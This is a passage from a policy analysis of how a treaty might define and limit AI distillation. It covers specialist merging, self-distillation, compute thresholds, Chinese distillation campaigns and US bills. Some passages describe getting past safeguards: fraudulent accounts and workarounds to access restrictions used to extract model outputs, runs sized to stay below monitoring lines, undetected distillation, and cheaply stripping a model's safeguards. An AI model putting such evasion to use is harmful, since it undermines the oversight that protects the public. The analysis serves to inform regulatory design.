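As early as 2015, distillation had produced a student model that was more accurate than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech models in the same way as a baseline model that was 58.9% accurate. The averaged predictions of the ten were 61.1% accurate, and a single student trained on those averages reached 60.8%. The researchers also built 61 specialist models for recognising similar-looking images, but had not yet shown that they could distil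 the specialists back into one network.

Developers of large language models now do this routinely. They want one model that is good at mathematics, programming and conversation, but reinforcement learning in one field tends to damage performance in another. Ma and colleagues, who work at Xiaomi and several universities, describe a way around the problem:

1. Train a general model on examples from every field.
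2. Make a copy for each field and improve it with reinforcement learning in that field alone.
3. Return to the general model and have it answer questions from all the fields. For each question, the specialist in that field grades the answer token by token, and the general model learns from the grades.

They compared this with other ways of combining mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering skills in a 30-billion-parameter model. A score of 0 matches the general model before specialisation, and a score of 1 matches the three specialists, each in its own field.

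| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average the specialists' weights | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning in one field after another | 0.78 |
| Train on text the specialists wrote | 0.82 |
| Add up the specialists' changes to the weights | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning in all fields at once | 0.88 |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 0.94 |

Distillation also brought the student close to the specialists' level quickly, after 25,000 to 30,000 examples in instruction following and software engineering, whereas joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field.

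Xiaomi used the method to train MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 12 tests, including these:

| Test | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
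| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat the best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, usually by less than a point. Such small margins are weak evidence, since AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. The student's gains over its earlier version are more convincing, especially in mathematics and software repair. The student got worse at creative writing, where the best teacher was its own earlier version.

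Whether a merged model raises the frontier depends on how the treaty measures capability. Suppose three specialist models each score 80 in a different field and 50 in the other two, so that each averages 60. A student model that scores 78 in all three fields raises the frontier from 60 to 78 if the treaty measures general ability by average score, but leaves it at 80 if the treaty uses the best score on any single test. Danger from AI agents probably depends more on a combination of abilities, because a long task such as a cyberattack requires planning and tool use as well as programming.

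Many other developers have adopted the technique this year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced the stage in which the model's predecessor was trained by reinforcement learning in several fields at once. NVIDIA added distillation from several teachers to its post-training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that learned from four specialist teachers and, for a small share of training, was trained to match itself. The model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) had twelve specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for reasoning and agentic work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

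DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA publish their weights, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Their results therefore show that merging can improve a developer's own best model, but not that it has produced a model better than the world's previous best. The method doesn't require a stronger outside model, so a developer at the frontier could also train its own specialists and merge them.

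The exact form of distillation may not matter much. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on teachers' text matches the on-policy method, and that merging weights recovers most of the gains. For specialists that share a base model, *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) runs the specialists on a few hundred of their own answers, then calculates the merged weights directly, layer by layer. The merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist. A clause that restricted only "distillation" would miss this method, since no student is trained. A drafter who worries about merging should describe the result, a single model with the skills of several, rather than the technique.

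#### Repeating the process

A developer can also specialise the merged model again. Ma and colleagues tried this once, with new specialists for mathematics and instruction following. The new specialists scored 1.03 on the scale above, and the student that learned from them rose from 0.94 to 0.99. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* calls such repetition a "self-reinforcing improvement cycle", but one extra round is weak evidence for a lasting cycle. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, and distillation brought most of it back into one general model, from which the next round could start.

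Merging also complicates a compute cap. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a company spends 9 × 10^23 on a base model and 5 × 10^22 on each of twelve specialists. Each specialist took 9.5 × 10^23 in total, which is under the cap. A student distilled from all twelve draws on at least 1.5 × 10^24, which is over the cap, but an inspector who counted only the base model and the final distillation would miss the excess. A frontier treaty, unlike the sample diffusion clause, should therefore count the compute used to train any teacher that a developer builds for the distillation.

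### Students that learn from themselves

In self-distillation, a model serves as its own teacher. The teacher must have some advantage over the student, or there would be nothing to learn. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher sees a worked solution along with the problem, while the student sees only the problem. The student attempts the problem, and training moves its probabilities towards those it would have given if it had seen the solution.

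*LoOPSD* (2026) instead creates a teacher by giving the student model extra computation, running a block of its layers more than once. The student learns to match the teacher without repeating the block, and then the developer searches the improved model for a new block to repeat. This raised accuracy in mathematical and logical reasoning for models of several sizes and families.

The strongest evidence against using the teacher's level as a limit comes from *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026). In its method, a developer trains a teacher very aggressively, then distils it into a student that stays closer to the original model. In one comparison, the teacher averaged 37.1% on mathematical tests, while its student averaged 74.9%, slightly above the 73.6% of a teacher trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning. The aggressively trained teacher had evidently learned something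 useful that did not show up in its own test scores.

Because self-distillation needs no better model to copy, the leading developer could use it on the world's best model. The main doubt is whether it works reliably. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and found that self-distillation improved reasoning only under narrow conditions. Under other conditions, answers grew longer without getting better, or performance declined or collapsed. Their models were far smaller than frontier systems, as was the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the *Extreme Region* experiments. Self-distillation can raise a model above its starting point, but it is unclear how often it would do so at the frontier.

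### Cheap students as research tools

A student that is weaker than its teacher can still help raise the frontier if developers use it to build something better. Reinforcement learning needs a model to attempt a very large number of tasks, and the computation each attempt takes depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion and the smaller one 13 billion. If distillation brought a model of the smaller size up to the larger one's level on some kind of task, a developer could run nearly four times as many attempts with the same computation.

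Cheap models can also write and grade training data. *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, says that leading models now need synthetic data, which other models help produce, to reach the frontier. Using synthetic data became practical only with models as good as GPT-4, because earlier ones made too many mistakes. A model well below the frontier can therefore still supply useful data for a frontier run.

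The same applies to automated research. Toner told the Senate that leading companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work, and that many researchers believe this could lead to a runaway feedback loop. Distillation would let a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. The effect may be larger under a compute cap that covers only training, since running a million copies of a small model to look for better methods would not count toward it.

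This is the least direct way for distillation to raise the frontier, and neither Toner nor the RLHF Book measures how much frontier research depends on distilled models. A company without distilled models could use its large models more sparingly or make small ones by ordinary training. A drafter who restricted everything that makes research cheaper would also have to restrict faster chips and better programming tools. Restricting what developers may do with a student model is more reasonable than banning it because somebody might misuse it.

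### When a frontier definition can exempt distillation

A definition of restricted research covers work on better distillation methods, while the rules on training runs cover routine use of a known method. Both activities can raise the frontier, so an exemption from either the definition or the rules needs much the same conditions. Distillation belongs in the access-only cell of the earlier table only when it meets those conditions.

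#### One finished teacher

The exemption should cover distillation from a single model that existed before a fixed date and whose capability is no higher than the reference level. Requiring a single model excludes distillation from a set of specialists, and the date prevents a company from first merging its specialists by another method and presenting the result as a single teacher. The rule should also exclude a teacher that has information or computation the student lacks, such as worked solutions or repeated layers, because self-distillation uses these advantages to get a better signal than the student could provide.

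Inspectors could check this with a register of approved teachers that lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On-policy distillation suits this check well. Ma and colleagues run each teacher as a separate service that receives the student's text and returns probabilities, while DeepSeek keeps the teachers' weights in central storage and loads them when needed. In both setups, an inspector could compare the files in use with the register and check a sample of the teacher's inputs for solutions.

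Training on a teacher's text is harder to check, because the text may have been generated months earlier on another company's computers. An inspector could test whether the registered teacher assigns a high probability to a sample of the text. That might expose text from a very different model, but probably not text from a closely related one.

#### A student no stronger than the teacher

This condition needs both a rule that inspectors can apply in advance and a test afterwards. The rule could require the student to have fewer parameters than its teacher, which is easy to verify and prevents a large student from overtaking a small teacher. The test is still needed because a small student can beat a larger teacher that performs badly.

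Afterwards, inspectors should test the finished student against both the teacher and the treaty's reference level. The *Extreme Region* result shows that a teacher's poor score is no guarantee of a poor student. The tests also need to be large. On n questions of similar difficulty, a score p has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 90% of questions right, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points with 30 questions and about half a point with 3,000. The questions must cover many fields, or a merged model could exceed the frontier in general ability without standing out on any one test. A developer who wants the exemption has a reason to submit a weakened model, so inspectors should check the model's fingerprint to confirm that it is the version the developer uses.

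#### No return to frontier training

The student must not be used as the starting point, teacher, grader or source of data for a system above the reference level. In monitored data centres, inspectors could require developers to declare every model that a large training run loads and to record which earlier models each one was derived from. A model's fingerprint alone would not be enough, because a few steps of further training change it.

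This is the hardest condition to enforce. Text generated by a student model can enter a training dataset without any record of its origin, and if the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can generate more of this text. If a student helps researchers find a better algorithm, the final training run will show no trace of it. The duty to report should therefore fall on whoever conducts the large run, since inspectors can find that developer more easily than they can track every copy of a small model. Even then, inspectors would have to rely on laboratory records and staff interviews to learn whether a distilled model had helped with the research.

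#### What the exemption would cover

A company making a smaller version of an existing chatbot could meet all three conditions if it kept the smaller version out of its frontier work. The exemption would still apply if another developer made the smaller version. The specialist merging in MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 would fail the first condition, and so would self-distillation. If the resulting models stayed below the reference level, a treaty could still allow the work under supervision, but not automatically.

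The conditions give less protection when research produces new methods, because they cover only the experiment, and the danger may come from what other people do with its findings. Ma and colleagues train a model on several teachers using the ordinary on-policy objective, with an added rule that sends each question to the right specialist. So a laboratory could satisfy every condition, publish a much better way to learn from one teacher, and thereby help a frontier developer merge ten specialists more effectively. An automatic exemption is therefore safest for distillation projects that use known methods. For a new method, the parties would have to ask whether it works equally well with several teachers, or with a model that teaches itself.

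## Distillation under a diffusion definition

In July 2026, amid reports that American officials might stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement opposing such a ban. Instead, it asked for measures including a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. In Anthropic's view, distillation cannot give China capabilities equal or superior to America's, but can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones.

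That assessment is fairly reassuring under a frontier definition but alarming under a diffusion definition. If an American company developed a dangerous capability, a Chinese developer would have it a few months later, and almost anyone could have it if that developer published the weights.

Anthropic argues that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch. Chinese developers can therefore build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow, which partly defeats the American restrictions on selling them chips. Distillation would undermine a compute cap in the same way. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but anyone can check this part of its argument with a short calculation.

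### A training run too small to monitor

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and trains it on 4 billion tokens of text that a stronger model has written. At about six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires no approval or oversight for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. It prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. The company's run uses about 1/13 of the compute allowed by the first threshold and 1/130 of that allowed by the second. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the company's run would take about 13.5 hours.

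The calculation assumes that the student trains on the text once and uses all its parameters for every token. Changing these assumptions makes little difference. The student could train on the text 13 times before the run reached the monitoring line. If the student were the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token, one pass would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The calculation leaves out failed attempts and the computation needed to generate the text, which runs on the chips of the teacher's owner.

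It also leaves out the student's original training, which is by far the largest omission. If the 32-billion-parameter model was first trained on 10 trillion tokens, that took about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2,500 times as much as the distillation. Nobody could lawfully repeat such a run under the draft's limit of 10^24, but the company doesn't need to, because it starts from a model that has already been trained.

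Scher and colleagues designed the post-training limit for such models. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Distillation is a small modification when measured in computation. They also observe that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP in total have so far appeared innocuous, but this gives no reassurance about a student model that started with two hundred times as much.

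An actor with no existing model to start from would be much worse off. By the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. A treaty's effect in limiting this kind of spread therefore depends heavily on which base models are public when it enters into force.

Distillation can also let people use a capability outside monitored buildings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CyberScoop. Even at half a byte per parameter, which is heavy compression, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. The largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold the whole model on its chips. A 32-billion-parameter student compressed the same way needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one chip. If the student matched K3 at some dangerous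 task, many more people could perform that task unobserved, even though K3's weights were already public.

A compute threshold set for the frontier does not limit this kind of spread, and lowering it enough to do so would make it close to unenforceable. To catch the company's run, the monitoring threshold would have to fall below 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would catch it, but 16 H100s pass that amount in under two hours, so the rule would also apply to much ordinary work at universities and small firms. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

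The teacher is easier to control. If its owner charges $10 per million tokens and an H100 costs $10 an hour (round figures chosen for illustration), the company pays $40,000 for the text and about $2,150 for its own computing. Nearly all the money goes to the teacher's owner, who can see the account, the questions and the number of answers. A diffusion treaty could therefore regulate access to the teacher, as long as the teacher's weights are not public.

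### How much distillation contributes

Several Chinese developers appear to have distilled American models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June.

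SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, which Anthropic attributes to four companies. Nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figures. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the whole collection would contain about 45 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on all of it once would take 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still just under the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Answers to long programming tasks may be much longer, which would put the run over the threshold.

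The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model gained. SCSP lists about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, or 0.3% of the total, and 13 million for MiniMax. But DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites a disclosure that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models and developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Some developers may also need fewer answers because they choose them better.

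AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a very small collection. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. At 2,000 tokens per example, one training pass would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the monitoring line.

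The same review found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to developers who are short of chips because a Chinese team can repeatedly reuse an American model's answer to a difficult question. Beijing encourages the technique as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese institutions use or propose to use distilled models for surveillance, military work and cyber operations. A count of the actors who reach a given capability level therefore has to include many actors besides AI developers.

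#### Main cause or one factor among several

Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

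Toner took a similar position in her Senate testimony in April. She said that several other factors were at least as important as distillation, and that public information did not show how much it contributed. Distillation helps with one ingredient of a model, its training data, and lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of the work. Unlike theft of the weights, it cannot copy a whole model.

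In a joint report of 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees drew partly on classified briefings, so outsiders cannot check all their evidence. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from one of Anthropic's models, but CyberScoop notes that he gave no details of how the government knew. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes the more cautious claim that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". Under a diffusion definition, that help is enough to make distillation a concern, whether or not it is the main cause of China's progress.

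#### What happened after the crackdown

American companies have since made their models harder to distill, which provides a rough test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI (Zhipu) had missed its target date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power abroad.

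Only the first of these delays is evidence about distillation, and that evidence comes from one anonymous source who also mentioned other causes. An American rule restricting Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, after the safeguards were introduced and before any release. Moonshot's forecast concerns that rule. Comparing Chinese progress before and after the crackdown would therefore measure the combined effect of both restrictions.

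Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. One release proves little, but it suggests that restricting distillation could have a side effect. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, losing access to a teacher model may push a follower towards research that can raise the frontier. A treaty that limited only diffusion would then encourage some of the work that a frontier definition is meant to stop.

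### How far behind the followers are

Whatever the cause, the delay before others catch up is short. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) matches an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index of many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data to compare the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, and also cites an average from Epoch AI's capability index. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, on the gap between the U.S. and China, for which Just Security gives an older average.

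| Source | What trails the leaders | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | Open models, average on its index | about 4 months |
| Sacks, quoted by Axios, June 2026 | Chinese models | 6 to 9 months |
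| Just Security | Chinese models, average since 2023 | about 7 months |

The first figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. It will drop again when somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag behind the frontier is probably longer.

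Short lags also predate the campaigns that Anthropic has described. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the leaders at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The gap has since narrowed, widened and narrowed again. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index shows the Chinese models about 26 points behind the American ones in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind that November. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

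SCSP acknowledges that such benchmark data cannot separate China's own progress from the gains due to distillation. To separate them, researchers would need to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers, or examine the companies' records. Researchers have run small training comparisons of this kind, but these don't show how much the teacher's answers improved a particular Chinese flagship model.

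It would help a drafter to know how much longer the lag would be if nobody could distill a closed model without permission. If the lag would be seven months, the older average, instead of three, a fully effective restriction would delay the spread of each new capability by about four months. That is long enough to repair a known flaw in widely used software but not to develop and manufacture a vaccine. The four-month figure is only a rough illustration, because the two lags come from different measures and Chinese developers were already distilling American models when the lag was seven months.

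#### Capabilities the teacher doesn't show

The lag can also differ between capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was close to the leading American models on standard tests but far behind at exploiting software flaws. One explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive questions, so Claude's answers would give a student model few examples to learn from. Tests by AISI, a government institute, fit this explanation. With system-level safeguards switched off, the American models showed cyber abilities that are almost impossible to reach through their public services.

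If this holds in general, a filter limits what a student model can learn as well as what a user can do. The House report gives a reason to doubt it. An American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu may have used its own reinforcement learning, or the ability may have followed from general programming skill, which no filter hides. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example implies a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six, but it shows that an open-weight model can reach this level without a teacher that demonstrates it on request.

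### How legislators have defined distillation

Domestic law has begun to define distillation, though for different purposes than a treaty would. New York's RAISE Act places safety duties on the developers of frontier models. The text the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million. It defined distillation as the use of a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The governor and the legislature later agreed on amendments, so the 2025 wording is an example of drafting rather than a guide to the law in force.

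That wording would not cover the company in the earlier example, which spends about $2,150 on computing and $42,150 in all. The $5 million floor is sensible in a law about safety plans, because it spares small developers the paperwork. In a diffusion clause, it would wrongly exempt the cheapest projects, which spread a capability furthest because far more actors can spend $42,000 on a student model than $5 million.

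The leading federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. It would require the government to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks", publish a list of them and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to those listed. It would also let the president freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates the Foreign Affairs Committee's approval to 22 April, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 43 to 0. The bill has not become law, and Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

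As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The definition applies only if the person also gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. It excludes anything the owner permits. The committee amended the bill before approving it, so some of this wording may have changed.

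Other sources also classify distillation mainly by whether it is permitted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the leading developers' industry group, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a second bill, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advise companies on defending against such attacks. According to Osmonbekov (2026), existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation as of June.

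Critics have objected to the emphasis on permission even as a basis for domestic law. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but argues that H.R. 8283 defines extraction too broadly because it relies heavily on terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them. LawAI, which studies AI law, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

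A treaty that limits diffusion faces a more basic difficulty, because the number of actors who end up with the capability is the same whether or not the owner agreed. The cases below assume that the teacher is a closed American model, except where the table shows otherwise, and that the student's developer is foreign and could not reach the dangerous level L without distillation.

| What the developer does | Extraction attack under H.R. 8283 as introduced? | Does another actor reach L? |
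|---|---|---|
| Uses fake accounts to train a student that reaches L | Yes | Yes |
| Trains the same student with the owner's permission | No | Yes |
| Trains the same student on an open-weight teacher | No | Yes, if the developer could not run the teacher itself |
| Breaks the terms of service to train a program that only sorts complaints | Yes | No |

The bill and a diffusion definition agree only on the first case. The difference is reasonable, because the bill is meant to protect one country's property and security. A treaty that used the bill's definition, however, would let an American company license its model to a hundred foreign developers but forbid a project that brings nobody closer to a dangerous capability.

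### What a diffusion clause has to specify

Together, the two American texts raise four questions that a treaty clause has to settle: how capable the teacher is, how capable the student becomes, what the project costs, and whether the teacher's owner agreed. Neither text sets a level of danger, so the treaty has to add one.

#### The teacher's level

H.R. 8283 protects any closed model that an American owns, however weak. The 2025 New York text requires a very large teacher, which is closer to what a diffusion clause needs, but it measures size by computation and cost. As efficiency improves, a model trained with much less than 10^26 operations could exceed L and make a good teacher. A better clause would test the teacher directly for the dangerous capability and cover any model at or above L.

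The test should use the answers that outsiders can obtain. If a company's filters reliably withhold everything that would teach a student model to attack computer networks, the treaty could let the company sell answers about other subjects for training, which would reward good filters. Zhipu's result is a reason not to rely on filters alone, so inspectors would still have to test the student.

A clause about teachers is much less useful once an open-weight model has reached L, because anyone can then query the teacher without an owner monitoring their use. The treaty could still restrict the publication of small students that run on ordinary hardware, but the best point of control would be gone. Open-weight models are three to six months behind closed ones, so one could reach L within half a year of the first closed model unless the treaty also restricts the release of weights.

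#### The student's level

The New York text covers only a student that is smaller than its teacher and has similar or equivalent capabilities. A diffusion clause should drop both conditions, because a student may be much less capable than an excellent teacher and still be above L, and a student as large as its teacher gives its new owner the same dangerous ability.

Inspectors should test the student for the specific danger that the treaty names, since K3 shows that a model can be near the frontier in general but far from it in one field. They should remove the student's safeguards before testing because, according to the House report, doing this to an open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. If the student would pass L without them, publishing it gives many actors the capability, even if the published version refuses dangerous requests.

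#### A floor that does not exempt the cheapest projects

The clause needs some minimum, or it would cover anyone who trains a toy model on a chatbot's answers. The student model's capability level can exclude most of these projects, because a toy model does not come near L. But a developer may not know in advance how capable a student model will be, and a treaty needs a simple rule for deciding which projects to examine.

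The definition could set a minimum amount of output from a covered teacher, measured in tokens. The teacher's owner can count these tokens, while nobody can easily count the operations on sixteen privately owned chips. If the minimum were a billion tokens, the owner would have to report the company that bought four billion, but not the Shanghai project, which used roughly 20 million. A minimum low enough to include that project would also include many ordinary business customers, so it could only be used to select customers for closer review.

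H.R. 8283 lists signs that can help with that closer look. They include the volume, pattern and timing of questions, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match between the questions and the development timetable of another model, such as the suspected student. In SCSP's example of suspicious timing, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. None of these signs is conclusive. SCSP points out that many customers of "transfer stations", intermediaries that resell access and hide who is asking, may have no interest in distillation. Toner warned the Senate that strict measures would also block legitimate customers.

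#### Why consent should be no defence

Under a diffusion clause, distilling a model with its owner's consent is as much a concern as distilling it without consent, even though property law would treat the first as a sale and the second as a theft. Export controls already work on this principle, since a manufacturer willing to sell a controlled machine abroad still needs a licence. A treaty could likewise forbid the owner of a covered teacher model to supply answers for training a student model unless the treaty's technical body had approved the student.

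Owners would remain important gatekeepers because they have the records, but their interests would not always match the treaty's aims. A company has much more reason to stop a rival from copying its model than to turn away a paying customer who wants to build a dangerous model in another field. Refusal therefore has to be a legal duty, and outside auditors need access to the records.

Dropping the consent test might also make the clause easier for China to accept. Scholars at Fudan University describe the American measures as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation". Chinese officials who met their American counterparts in July defended distillation as a standard technique and, according to Reuters, said only that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. A clause based on the teacher's level would apply equally to an American company that distilled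 a Chinese model. It would still favour whoever had already passed L, for now mainly American companies.

#### Research and routine use

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes needed little new science, so a ban on research would barely affect them. The treaty should therefore limit distillation mainly through its rules on model access and training, with the definition of restricted research as a supplement.

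The definition would cover work that makes distillation cheaper, harder to detect or possible where it previously failed. Jamestown reports that some Chinese researchers are already studying how to distill a model without detection. The definition would also cover a method that needed only a quarter of the teacher's answers. In the earlier example, that method would cut the company's total cost from $42,150 to about $10,500 and leave the teacher's owner with fewer queries to notice.

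The sample diffusion clause given earlier restricts a method that halves either the computation or the money an actor needs. In this example, a method that halved the company's computation without reducing the number of answers would save about $1,075, or less than 3% of the bill. The clause would restrict that method even though it would let hardly anyone new reach L. For distillation, the clause should instead count the whole cost of obtaining the student, including the answers. It should treat methods of avoiding detection separately, because their effect does not show up in the price.

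## Combining the two definitions and ruling on borderline research

A treaty can contain both a frontier clause and a diffusion clause, but its drafters then have to specify how the two interact. They could restrict research covered by either clause, or only research covered by both. They could also create tiers, banning research that would raise the frontier and supervising research that would only widen access.

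### Three ways to combine the tests

If meeting either test is enough for research to be restricted, the only research allowed is work that neither raises the frontier nor brings more actors up to the dangerous level L. The drawback is that this rule is broad. Developing a cheaper way to reproduce a model that dozens of companies already have would be as illegal as taking a step towards superintelligence.

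Far less research is restricted if it must meet both tests. Distillation from a single teacher is allowed because it does not raise the frontier, and an architecture that works only in very large runs is allowed because it brings nobody new up to L. This rule also gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret. A leading company that keeps a powerful method to itself does not widen access, so its research stays legal unless it plans to publish. A drafter who fears loss of control would want roughly the opposite incentive.

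Reviewers will also make mistakes, which will affect the three rules' results differently. Suppose reviewers apply each test correctly 90% of the time, and their errors on the two tests are independent.

| What the research would really do | Either test | Both tests | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the frontier and widen access | 99% restricted | 81% restricted | 90% banned, 9% supervised |
| Raise the frontier only | 91% restricted | 9% restricted | 90% banned, 1% supervised |
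| Widen access only | 91% restricted | 9% restricted | 10% banned, 81% supervised |
| Neither | 19% restricted | 1% restricted | 10% banned, 9% supervised |

The either-test rule stops almost one in five harmless projects, while the both-tests rule misses almost one in five of the projects that do both kinds of damage. A reviewer who overestimates a method's savings will probably do so on both tests, which would make the two rules agree more often. They also agree more often under a compute cap, because most efficiency gains then both raise the best achievable capability and widen access.

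For a drafter who mainly fears loss of control, tiers with two additions are the best of the three options. First, supervision has to include the power to stop publication, because nobody can withdraw a method once others have read it. Scher suggests that organisations doing high-risk work submit their results for review before publishing, with automated classifiers to speed up the review. Second, the treaty should ban access research that would let people train near-frontier systems undetected, since the ban on frontier research depends on detecting violations.

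A ban at the frontier also makes the supervised tier less critical. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A drafter who mainly fears biological misuse might reverse the tiers, but would then have to accept that supervised frontier research may produce the next dangerous capability.

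### Rulings on seven kinds of research

The rulings below apply the sample frontier and diffusion clauses to new methods, not routine use of old ones. They assume a compute cap and a level L that at least one open-weight model has reached. They also count the hardware needed to run a model as part of the cost of obtaining it, which the sample diffusion clause leaves unclear. The last column applies the tiers with both additions.

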